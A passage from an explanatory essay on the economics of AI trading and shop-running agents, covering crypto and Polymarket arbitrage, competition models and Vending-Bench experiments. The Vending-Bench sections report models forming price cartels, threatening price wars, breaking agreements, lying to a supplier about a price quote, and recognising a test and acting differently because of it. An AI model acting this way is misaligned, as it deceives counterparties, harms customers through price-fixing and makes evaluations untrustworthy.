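Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger on which programs can trade cryptocurrencies. It adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and bots that detect the same price gap compete to trade first in the next block by offering higher transaction fees, known as gas fees. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) called these contests "priority gas auctions" and modelled how the bots bid. Whoever assembles the block collects the fees, and can end up with much of the profit from the price gap.

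On newer blockchains the main cost is often failed attempts. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) found nearly 1.4 billion transactions that changed nothing on the ledger except for paying a fee. Their data covered Ethereum and two cheaper networks built on top of it, Optimism and Base, from September 2023 to July 2025. Such transactions made up 2.6% of the total on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base. Bots seeking arbitrage and similar profits sent 68% of those on Base, so about a quarter of all transactions on that network were failed attempts of this kind.

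The difference comes partly from how each network works. On Ethereum, bots can use services that test a transaction first and submit it only if it would succeed, so a failed attempt costs little. Optimism and Base have no comparable services, keep waiting transactions private, and produce a block every two seconds. Bots there have little time to find a price gap before sending a trade, so they send trades that check for one while running and stop if there is none. They pay a small fee for each attempt.

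Pahari and colleagues found that most of the arbitrage bots that work this way lose money once failed attempts are counted. This doesn't fit Tullock's model, in which any contestant that expects a loss could do better by spending nothing. Perhaps the owners overestimate their chances, or keep an unprofitable bot running in the hope of one large win. Counting only the successful trades would make most of these bots look profitable.

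Trading fees can remove much of the profit even when every attempt succeeds. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measures a kind of arbitrage in which a trader converts one currency into another through a third when that yields slightly more than converting directly. On Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, traders made more than $73 million from these conversions before fees and $31.2 million after.

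How much a trader lost to fees depended on the kind of order. Traders who accepted existing offers at both steps, the quickest method, made an average of 16 cents per conversion before fees and 4 cents after. Those who posted their own offer at one step and waited for someone to accept it made 22 cents before fees and 15 cents after. Exchanges commonly charge their largest customers lower fees, so two bots running the same program may keep quite different amounts.

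### The $40 million on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose three candidates are running in an election and "yes" shares in them cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. One of them has to win, so a trader who buys all three for 95 cents is certain to receive $1. A trader can profit in the same way when the "yes" and "no" shares for one question together cost less than $1.

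Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made $39.6 million from price gaps in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from mismatched "yes" and "no" prices on single questions and $29 million from events with several possible outcomes. The ten most successful accounts together made $8.2 million. The top account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, or nearly $500 per transaction.

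This seems to be the source of a figure that still appears in the press. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, March 2026) reported that arbitrage traders had taken about $40 million from Polymarket in a year. The data were nearly a year old by then and came from a period when Polymarket charged no trading fees.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases up to about an hour apart as parts of the same trade, and didn't require a trader to buy shares in unlikely outcomes. Someone who buys "yes" at 40 cents and "no" at 50 cents half an hour later, after some news, is guaranteed a 10-cent profit but took a risk in between. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules to events with several outcomes. They counted only complete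 sets of shares bought within ten minutes, or sets that a trader exchanged on Polymarket within about ten seconds of buying them. For the same twelve months they found $291,424, about 1% of the earlier $29 million.

The true figure probably lies between the two, because the strict rules also miss traders who took their profit more slowly. Both estimates measure profit before subtracting what the traders spent on software, computers and staff.

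Gebele and colleagues also tracked the profit from each exchange of shares. The median was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Over the same period, more traders took part and more of the exchanges lost money. This is consistent with growing competition, although Gebele and colleagues note that changes in the kinds of markets and in how much people traded could also have contributed.

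Profit per gap therefore fell on Polymarket but stayed constant between the futures and the fund, probably because Polymarket traders also compete on price. Many post their own offers and wait, so a trader content with a profit of 1 cent per share can take business from one who insists on 5. Competition leaves the profit per gap unchanged only if traders cannot win the trade by accepting less.

### How long the gaps last in 2026

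Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the best available Polymarket prices for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. In more than 75 million snapshots, they found only seven usable price gaps between the two sides of a single question during play. The median gap lasted 3.6 seconds, but they could check each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they would have missed most shorter ones. A trader who put at most $100 into each of the seven would have made $210 in total.

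Gaps between related questions, such as who will win and by how much, were more common. There were 290, and those that opened during play lasted a median of 16 seconds and returned about 1%. But in 77% of cases few shares were available, 14.8 on average, so a typical profit was about 15 cents. An agent that made that much on all 290 would have earned about $44 in a month, before fees.

Some gaps stay open much longer because traders have to tie up capital and wait to collect the profit. Polymarket lets a trader immediately swap a set of "no" shares for cash and the matching "yes" shares, but not the reverse, so a trader who buys a full set of cheap "yes" shares has to hold them until the event is over. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 gaps that traders could cash in immediately and 2,098 that required holding shares until the event was over.

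Of the 624 gaps with duration data, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Speed is of little use for these longer gaps. A gap of 1% that pays out after six months returns about 2% a year, which may be less than the money could earn in a savings account.

### Who wins and what the fees take

Two analyses from 2026 seem to disagree about whether bots make money on Polymarket. In April, Silverman, Popper and Patino reported for Bloomberg in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that automated accounts had gained $131 million since the start of 2025. In August, the data company Bitquery found in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* that such accounts were losing money as a group.

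| | Bloomberg | Bitquery |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bot | at least 50 trades per active day on average, or 1,000 in all | orders in every hour of at least one day, usually less than a minute apart |
| Share of accounts | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of trading | 75% of volume | 63% of trades, 28% of the money |
| Period for profits | January 2025 to spring 2026 | 11 to 19 August 2026 |
| Result for bots as a group | gain of $131 million | loss of $2.8 million |

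The shares in the Bloomberg column come from BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Bloomberg's rule would count someone who places 1,000 bets by hand over a year as a bot. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of the nearly 12,000 active accounts in its sample had made 1,000 or more trades in only six weeks. Pew chose accounts from recent trades on ten popular events, so it would have picked up more heavy traders than a random sample. Bitquery's stricter rule misses any bot that pauses.

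Fees explain much of the remaining difference between Bloomberg's figures and Bitquery's. In Bloomberg's, the bots gained the same $131 million that other traders lost, so fees cannot have been deducted from both sides. Bitquery does deduct fees. The 3,362 machine-run accounts in its data lost $473,000 to other traders in those nine days and paid another $2.35 million in fees.

Bitquery's result covers only short-lived markets over a very short period, and it doesn't appear to include the rebates that Polymarket pays to traders who post offers. Bloomberg's data cover a longer period, so they are better evidence on trading profits before fees, but they cannot show how much the bots kept.

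Most bots lost money in both analyses. Only 34% of the bots in Bitquery's analysis finished ahead, compared with 38% of other accounts. In Bloomberg's data, most of the gain went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. A contest with many entrants and few winners would produce a similar pattern.

Polymarket began charging trading fees in January 2026, at first only in markets on a cryptocurrency's price 15 minutes later. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), only a trader who accepts an existing offer pays, and the fee is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share's price. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives a 4% rate for politics markets, which makes the fee 1 cent on a share priced at 50 cents and 0.04 cents on one priced at 99 cents. A trader who has to buy two shares near 50 cents to close a gap therefore pays about 2 cents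 in fees and cannot profit from a smaller gap.

One successful bot initially kept making money after the fee arrived. Its account, 0x8dxd, had reportedly started with $300 and seemed to exploit the delay between price changes on large cryptocurrency exchanges and Polymarket's odds. Its profit for the month rose from $438,000 to almost $512,000 between 6 and 9 January, according to the Ukrainian report *Торговий бот на Polymarket перетворив $300 на $550 000*, which repeats reporting by the news site Finbold. By August, Bitquery had counted $1.83 million in fees from the account, more than three times its reported total profit in January. Bitquery does not report whether the account still had a net profit.

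The fees' effect on the market as a whole is harder to determine. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) uses the start of fees as a natural experiment but claims only to show the direction and rough size of the effects. In theory, casual traders leave when trading gets more expensive, so well-informed arbitrageurs make up a larger share of those who remain. That would reduce the profits of a bot that made its money from casual traders.

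### What a win measures

Winning an arbitrage race is as much evidence of a fast connection, low fees and available capital as of good reasoning. Finance professor Joshua Della Vedova found that bots bought earlier and at better prices than ordinary traders, but did not predict outcomes better. Ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often and still lost money. That doesn't make them better forecasters, because anyone who always buys shares at 90 cents should be right about 90% of the time.

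The Polymarket arbitrage that required the most interpretation also earned very little. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare more than 46,000 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections to find those whose outcomes were logically linked. After an automatic check and a review by hand, 13 pairs remained. Traders had made about $95,000 from them, or 0.2% of the $39.6 million. A stronger model might find more links, but profits may also be limited by how few shares are on offer, as in the basketball markets.

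Small differences in cost can matter much more than this kind of insight. Suppose the ten agents in Tullock's contest for $100,000 reason equally well, but one agent's owner gets a 50% discount on speed. That agent would win 53% of the contests and keep an average of about $27,700 per contest, while each of the others would keep about $277.

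## Price competition between agents that run shops

Shops share their customers, unlike traders in an arbitrage race, where one trader collects the whole prize. Each shop can win more customers at any time by charging less, so new rivals reduce both *p*, the chance of a sale, and *m*, the margin. How far these fall depends on how the shops compete, and the two standard economic models of competition lead to very different results.

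### Two models of competing sellers

In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, sellers choose their prices. Suppose two shops sell the same umbrella, buy it for $7, and have enough stock to serve everyone. Buyers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $12 and 100 people want an umbrella, each shop sells 50 and makes $250. A shop that cuts its price to $11.99 sells all 100 and makes $499. The other shop can then cut its price to $11.98. Undercutting by a cent raises a shop's profit whenever the margin is more than two cents, so the price falls almost to $7 and both shops make almost no profit.

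Two sellers are enough to eliminate profits through price competition, and adding more makes no further difference. A shop makes a profit only if its costs are lower than its rival's. If one shop can buy umbrellas for $6.50 and its rival pays $7, the first can charge $6.99, sell to everyone and keep 49 cents on each. An agent that bargains better with suppliers than its rivals therefore earns roughly the difference between their costs and its own, while equally good agents earn nothing, however skilled they are.

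Simple pricing programs usually compete prices down close to cost, but they can take a long time. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination and ran each pair for 10 million rounds. Prices ended close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. Pairs that could work out what every possible price would have earned reached that level within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own sales needed a median of 600,000. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would take 68 years to complete 600,000 rounds, so a money-earning test could end long before competition had removed the margin.

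Augustin Cournot's older model, from 1838, has sellers who choose quantities. Each decides how much stock to bring to market, and the price settles at whatever level sells all of it. Let the price be *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total quantity, and let each unit cost *c*. A seller that brings *q* units earns

*q* × (*a* − *bQ* − *c*)

One more unit earns the current margin, *a* − *bQ* − *c*, but also lowers the price of the seller's other units, which costs it *bq*. It stops adding stock when the two are equal. If *n* identical sellers all do this, then *Q* is *nq*, each brings (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)) units, and each earns

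(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²)

For umbrellas that cost $7, suppose *a* is $27 and *b* is a tenth of a cent:

| Sellers | Price | Margin | Each sells | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.00 | $10.00 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $13.67 | $6.67 | 6,667 | $44,400 | $88,900 |
| 4 | $11.00 | $4.00 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $64,000 |
| 9 | $9.00 | $2.00 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $36,000 |

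With nine sellers, each has a fifth of the single seller's margin and a fifth of its sales, so each earns a twenty-fifth of the single seller's profit. Profit falls more gradually than in Bertrand's model because a seller that has already fixed its stock cannot take all of a rival's customers.

Bertrand's model suits sellers who can change prices in seconds and always have more to sell, such as sellers of software. Cournot's better fits a shop that orders goods weeks ahead. Differences between products also protect the margin, because some buyers will pay more for the one they prefer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market from earlier research, in which four sellers offer slightly different products. Each unit costs $1.00 to supply, and the competitive price is $1.33. With two sellers, the competitive price would be about $1.47. A single owner of all four products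 would charge $2.05.

### A vending machine with and without rivals

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, runs the best-known experiment in which the same models run shops both alone and against rivals. In the solo version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The agent owes $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

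The simulator also creates problems for the agent. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and send another. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the aim as measuring reliability over a long period rather than reasoning on a single problem.

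In an arena run, several agents operate vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent only on its own final balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports solo and arena results for the three models. Each model ran alone six times, and then all three competed in four arena games.

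| Model | Average balance, solo | Average balance, arena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

All three models earned less when they had rivals, although the models themselves were the same. Each agent was tested in two markets that differed mainly in the number of other sellers, so the results come close to isolating the effect of competition, which a single earnings figure cannot do.

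Profits fell much less than they would in the textbook models. Three equal Cournot sellers would each earn a quarter of what one earns alone, and three Bertrand sellers would earn almost nothing. The vending agents kept between 72% and 87% of their solo gains, not counting the $500 they started with. Together they gained about $25,000 in an average arena game, far more than the $13,900 GPT-6 Sol gained alone.

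A single agent was therefore not collecting all the profit the location could yield. One machine may not hold enough stock for everyone who would buy, or three machines with different products may draw more purchases than one. An agent also earns some of its profit by bargaining with suppliers, and it keeps those savings when a rival arrives unless a price war forces it to pass them on to customers. Andon Labs found that the best solo performers were good at getting low prices from suppliers.

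The exact percentages are unreliable because there were so few runs. On its public leaderboard, Andon Labs gives the five highest averages ranges of plus or minus about $1,070 to $2,090. If the September averages are similarly uncertain, the $1,141 fall for Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, and so could the order of the two weaker models. Grok 4.7 finished $1,302 ahead of Opus 5.5 in solo runs but $164 behind it in the arena. The $3,898 fall for GPT-6 Sol is harder to explain by chance.

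The three models also had different opponents. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, never competed with another copy of itself, while the other two models always competed with GPT-6 Sol. An arena with three copies of GPT-6 Sol, or with ten machines, might produce a much larger fall.

The balances do not include the cost of running the models. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra has the highest solo balance, $15,515, but subtracting these fees cuts its lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

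Later models can also recognize a simulation once it has been published. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report on an Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 realized that it was taking the test. It recalled from the research paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. That knowledge ought to help in setting prices, but the agent also suspected that failed suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th.

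### Agreements to keep prices up

Sellers can avoid a price war by agreeing on a minimum price. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed this to its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in an arena game in July 2026, suggesting that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The drinks cost the sellers $1.50, so the minimum left a margin of at least 65 cents. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Water sales from Opus's machine fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the new price the next day, and Sol complained to the simulation's management that Opus had broken the agreement and asked that it be fined or disqualified.

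An example with invented sales figures shows why Sol's move was tempting. Customers buy 30 drinks a day from three machines. When all three charge $2.15, each sells ten drinks and makes $6.50 in profit. If one machine alone drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If its rivals then cut their prices to cost permanently, it forgoes $6.50 in profit every later day, which more than cancels the gain within two days. If they only match its $2.14, as Opus did, it makes $6.40 a day instead of $6.50 and takes 127 days to lose what it gained.

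Economists have a general condition for when an agreement holds. Suppose each of *n* sellers values a dollar tomorrow at *δ* dollars today, where *δ* is between 0 and 1, and any cheating ends the agreement for good. If the agreed price yields a total profit of *π* a day, a loyal seller receives *π*/*n* every day, which is worth *π*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) in all. A cheat gets almost the whole *π* once and nothing after that. Loyalty pays if

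*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

*δ* must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and 0.9 with ten, so agreements get harder to sustain as more sellers enter. A known end date also weakens agreements, and Vending-Bench agents know that they have exactly one year. Nobody can punish cheating on the last day, so sellers who expect cheating then have little reason to keep to the agreement the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

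The July agents kept making agreements anyway. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. It tried to divide the market by product type. It also offered rivals discounted wholesale goods if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. The agents could report one another, but the management never intervened.

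Other Claude models had done similar things earlier in the year. Futurism described an arena game in which Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they ran short, so some of its balance came from competitors rather than customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

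None of the three September models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. But in one solo run it lied to a new supplier. It was paying $1.35 for sodas and said its current supplier charged $1.00, a price it had asked for but not got. The new supplier matched the false quote. Such lies can also raise a solo score, so a solo run does not measure business skill alone either.

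The available figures don't show that the July cartels protected profits better than September's ordinary competition. TechFeed, a Japanese aggregator relaying another outlet's report, gives final July balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 alone and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619, so their July balances were roughly 37% and 23% lower. The comparison with September is weak because the models and rivals were different and the July balances are second-hand. But agreements that sellers break within a day probably don't raise prices for long.

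If those figures are right, the two models also swapped ranks, since Opus 5 had been ahead in solo runs. The two kinds of run are easy to confuse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's solo average of $11,182 in its account of the competition, as if the agent had earned it against rivals.

### High prices without any agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating if each learns that cutting its price makes the others cut theirs. In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs could do this. Their two sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation and updates it after every round. As Lee recounts, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other,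 the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

Other researchers dispute how much of this is coordination. A program that has not experimented enough may never have discovered that undercutting pays, so its high price would reflect a failure to learn. This objection is weaker against evidence from actual markets. Assad and colleagues, whose 2024 study of German petrol stations Lee summarizes, found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

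Language models reach high prices faster than the earlier programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents set prices in simulated markets, with instructions to maximize long-run profit and no mention of cooperating. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, partly to avoid setting off a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

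Sellers can divide up products, as well as keep prices high, without communicating. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents competed as Cournot sellers of more than one product and drifted towards dividing the market, with each leaving the product that the other could supply more cheaply. Dividing markets can raise profits, as the Cournot table shows. If two markets each offer $100,000 to a single seller, two firms that compete in both earn about $88,900 apiece, but they would earn $100,000 apiece by taking one market each.

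Lee tested whether this depends on which models are competing. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and each seller ran on a small, cheap version of Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs each, and scored each market on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit a single owner of all four products would make.

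Four Claude sellers reached 79% on this scale, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. A seller in the all-Claude market made about 60% more per round than one in the all-DeepSeek market, although both had the same costs and buyers. Four GPT sellers showed no gain, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so larger models that think before answering may behave differently.

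In the mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up by opening with the highest prices and keeping them highest, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by pricing a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. By Lee's figures, if three sellers hold the single-owner price of $2.05 and the fourth drops to $1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per round, while the others' profits each fall from 0.20 to 0.08.

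Even with the same kind of model, prices depend on what each agent sees. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents the full record of past prices, including the rival's, and had them set a price every round. These agents kept prices well above cost even when the goods were identical. Other agents received only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed, prices fell close to cost. Hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history lowered prices the most.

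### Willingness to fix prices as part of the score

An arena balance therefore depends partly on whether the agents in the market are willing to keep prices high. Suppose two models are equally good at finding suppliers, managing stock and predicting demand, but only one will join a cartel. Three copies of that model could agree to keep prices high and finish with more money than three copies of the other.

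When different agents compete, keeping prices high can lower an agent's score instead. An agent that keeps its promises while a rival undercuts it loses customers, as Opus 5 briefly did in July and Gemini did more steadily in Lee's markets. The highest earner may be an agent that encourages others to hold their prices and then charges slightly less. Its score partly reflects its willingness to take advantage of rivals, and would fall if they learned to retaliate.

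The kind of rival matters just as much when the agents have no agreement with each other. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language-model agents competing against standard learning programs earned about 71% of the market's total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting programs that were slow to adjust. Another language-model agent earned only 29% against a faster program that stayed a step or two below the agent's price. Language models would therefore look like excellent price-setters in a test against the slower programs, but not in one against the faster program.

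Training that discourages collusion may lower scores too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and made less money. But it also did worse in solo runs, where there is nobody to collude with, so avoiding cartels cannot fully explain the lower earnings. It had also largely stopped deceiving suppliers, and both this and differences in skill may account for some of the solo decline.

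A rule against price-fixing would solve only part of the problem. Suleyman's 2026 version of the million-dollar test requires the agent to make its money legally, which would presumably rule out July's $2.15 price floor. But a violation of competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and agents that keep prices high by watching one another have not made one. Lee also summarizes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling agents not to collude had little effect, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. Agents in Andon Labs' July arena could complain to management, but there was no enforcement.

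It is also unclear whether agents would fix prices outside a simulation. The July models knew they were in one, according to Inc. Russia, and people who would not lie in business will bluff in a board game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that nobody has yet shown that current models reliably distinguish games from reality.

### Twenty retailers bidding for the same stock

The vending agents can usually buy as much stock as they can pay for. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which retailers have to compete for stock as well as for customers. Each of the 20 retailers is run by a different language model and starts with 22,500 in play money. Zheng and colleagues ran ten games of six rounds each.

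Every round begins with auctions for a limited supply of eight products. The highest bidders get the stock and pay what they bid, so a retailer has to bid enough to win stock while still leaving itself a margin. Each retailer then sets its prices and writes a short advertising slogan. The simulator compares the slogan with a hidden description of each buyer, who might be a bargain-hunter or care about ethical sourcing. The closer the match, the more likely that buyer is to notice the shop. Buyers then choose the cheapest shop they have noticed that still has the product.

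Profits were very uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26,104, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 13,368 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 10,619. These four made about 73% of the total profit of all 20 retailers. The median retailer made roughly 1,650, and one lost money. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but profits may well be uneven among newer models too.

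Better advertising probably explains little of the gap, since all 20 models matched their slogans to buyers about equally well. Access to stock differed far more. The two Gemini models and o3 met between 19% and 42% of the demand for their goods, while each of the other 17 met less than 10%. Buyers always choose the cheapest shop they have noticed, as in Bertrand's model, yet the Gemini models kept 17% to 19% of their revenue as profit. Bertrand's result requires rivals with enough stock to serve every customer, and most of these rivals had almost no stock.

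Some failures had nothing to do with business judgement. Qwen3 30B made zero profit because it never submitted a valid bid, and in this market a bid with a formatting error wins no stock. It would have scored zero against any rivals, whereas GPT-4o's profit of 7,619 depended on what 19 other models were willing to pay for the same goods.

Market-Bench never tests a model without competitors, so its results don't show how much profit each model lost to competition. But the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent clearly made some of its profit because its rivals were weaker. The 20 retailers made about 119,400 in total. If Gemini 2.5 Pro ran all 20 shops and the total stayed the same, each shop would make about 6,000, a sixth of what the agent made against other models. The total would probably fall, because 20 equally skilled bidders would push up the price they paid for stock.

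## Cheap services and the falling price of AI

Most retailers in Market-Bench had too little stock to take customers away from the leaders, but an agent selling digital services can serve every customer it wins. If it can write one market report or repair one website, it can do a thousand more by buying more computation. Its buyers can also often use the same AI model themselves.

### From the human price to the model's price

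Suppose freelance researchers charge $50 for a short report on a town's restaurants. An agent can write an equally good report with $5 worth of AI, and nobody else has thought of using one yet. Its owner offers the report for $49, attracts buyers who would have hired a freelancer, and makes $44 on each sale. The owner would have to sell about 20,500 reports to gain $900,000.

A few weeks later, other sellers set up agents on the same model. They also pay $5 a report, so one asks $40, another asks $30, and Bertrand-style undercutting brings the price down to just over $5. Freelancers can't match that and leave the market. The first agent's reports are as good as before, but its margin on each has shrunk from $44 to a few cents.

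Finally, buyers stop going to sellers, because anyone with access to the model can type in the request themselves. Consumers already have their own agents. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* mentions Muse, a free app from Meta that can search the internet, negotiate and complete purchases.

AI companies may also sell the finished work themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work instead of tokens (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). A company that sold reports this way would compete with the agents that run on its models.

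### The cost-gap rule

All three stages follow from one rule. If several suppliers offer the same quality, the cheapest can charge at most what the next cheapest would need to cover its costs. Let *c*₁ be the lowest cost of supplying one report, *c*₂ the next lowest, and *v* the most that a buyer would pay. Then

margin ≤ min(*v*, *c*₂) − *c*₁

At first the next-cheapest supplier is a freelancer who charges $50, and later it is another agent that charges $5. Buyers can also supply themselves by ordering directly from the model. If that costs a buyer $9, including $4 for ten minutes of their time, even a sole seller can't charge more than $9.

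A more capable agent can earn a higher margin because it spends less per job than its rivals. Suppose two agents repair websites, each attempt costs $4 in AI usage, and both retry until the repair passes their tests. One succeeds 80% of the time, so it needs 1.25 attempts on average and spends $5 per repair, while the other succeeds 40% of the time and spends $10. The better agent can charge just under $10 and keep almost $5. If its rival switches to the same model, both spend $5 and the margin disappears, even though the first agent is as reliable as before.

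A small experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests how much people gain from having a stronger model when others have a weaker one. Huxiu's *新江湖演义* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, describes how 69 employees let Claude agents trade their real possessions, with a budget of $100 each. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. Agents on the stronger model closed about two more deals each and sold the same item for $3.64 more on average. In the most extreme case, a folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

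That advantage came from bargaining, not lower costs, and all the traders worked for one company, so it is only a rough guide. But if everyone had the stronger model, sellers could hardly keep all of the advantage, because buyers would negotiate better too.

The rule also seems to describe the AI companies' own prices. Anyone can download and run an "open-weight" model, so a company that charged far more than the hardware costs would soon lose customers to a cheaper competitor. For this reason, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect open-weight models to sell at close to the cost of the chips needed to run them.

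The owner of a closed model has more freedom to set prices, but only while the alternatives are worse or more expensive. Roytburg, citing figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reported that US businesses paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI in early September 2026. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said prices are "relative to the other products available on the market" and thought that Anthropic probably had some power over its prices but that its advantage was shrinking.

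### Two effects of cheaper AI

Cheaper AI lowers an agent's running costs. If its competitors get the same saving, it also lowers the price the agent can charge. In economics, pass-through is the share of a cost reduction that reaches buyers as a lower price.

Suppose the AI needed for the restaurant report falls from $5 to 50 cents, a saving of $4.50. The table shows the highest price that the rule allows, before and after the fall, for an agent with different competitors:

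| Next-cheapest supplier | Price | Margin | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers at $50 | $50 → $50 | $45 → $49.50 | 0% |
| Buyers themselves, with $4 of their time | $9 → $4.50 | $4 → $4 | 100% |
| A rival agent that uses twice as much AI | $10 → $1 | $5 → $0.50 | 200% |
| A rival agent with the same costs | $5 → $0.50 | $0 → $0 | 100% |

An agent that competes only with freelancers keeps the whole saving and earns 10% more per report, but it keeps none of the saving if it competes with an equally good agent.

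The agent with a less efficient rival does worse, because the rival saves twice as much. The agent's margin falls by 90%, even though it still needs only half as much AI as the rival. Using AI efficiently saves a lot of money per report when AI is expensive, but only a few cents when AI is nearly free. Agents of different ability could therefore earn increasingly similar amounts as AI gets cheaper, at least where greater ability means using less AI.

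Lower prices also bring in new buyers, which a table of margins leaves out. Cournot's model includes them. With *n* identical sellers, the price in that model works out at

(*a* + *nc*) / (*n* + 1)

where *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. Each dollar off the cost *c* therefore takes *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars off the price, so pass-through is 50% with one seller and 90% with nine. If *a* is $50, nine sellers charge $9.50 when a report costs them $5 and $5.45 when it costs 50 cents. Each one's profit rises by 21%, because it sells more reports at a slightly higher margin. A single seller's profit rises by 21% as well.

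In Cournot's model, cheaper AI harms sellers only indirectly, by lowering the cost of starting a business and so attracting more competitors. Sellers keep entering until each one's profit only just covers that cost. If starting a report business costs $4,000 and the market supports nine sellers, cutting the cost to $40 makes room for 99, each earning $40 before subtracting the startup cost.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

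Estimates of the fall in AI prices range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers hold different things fixed.

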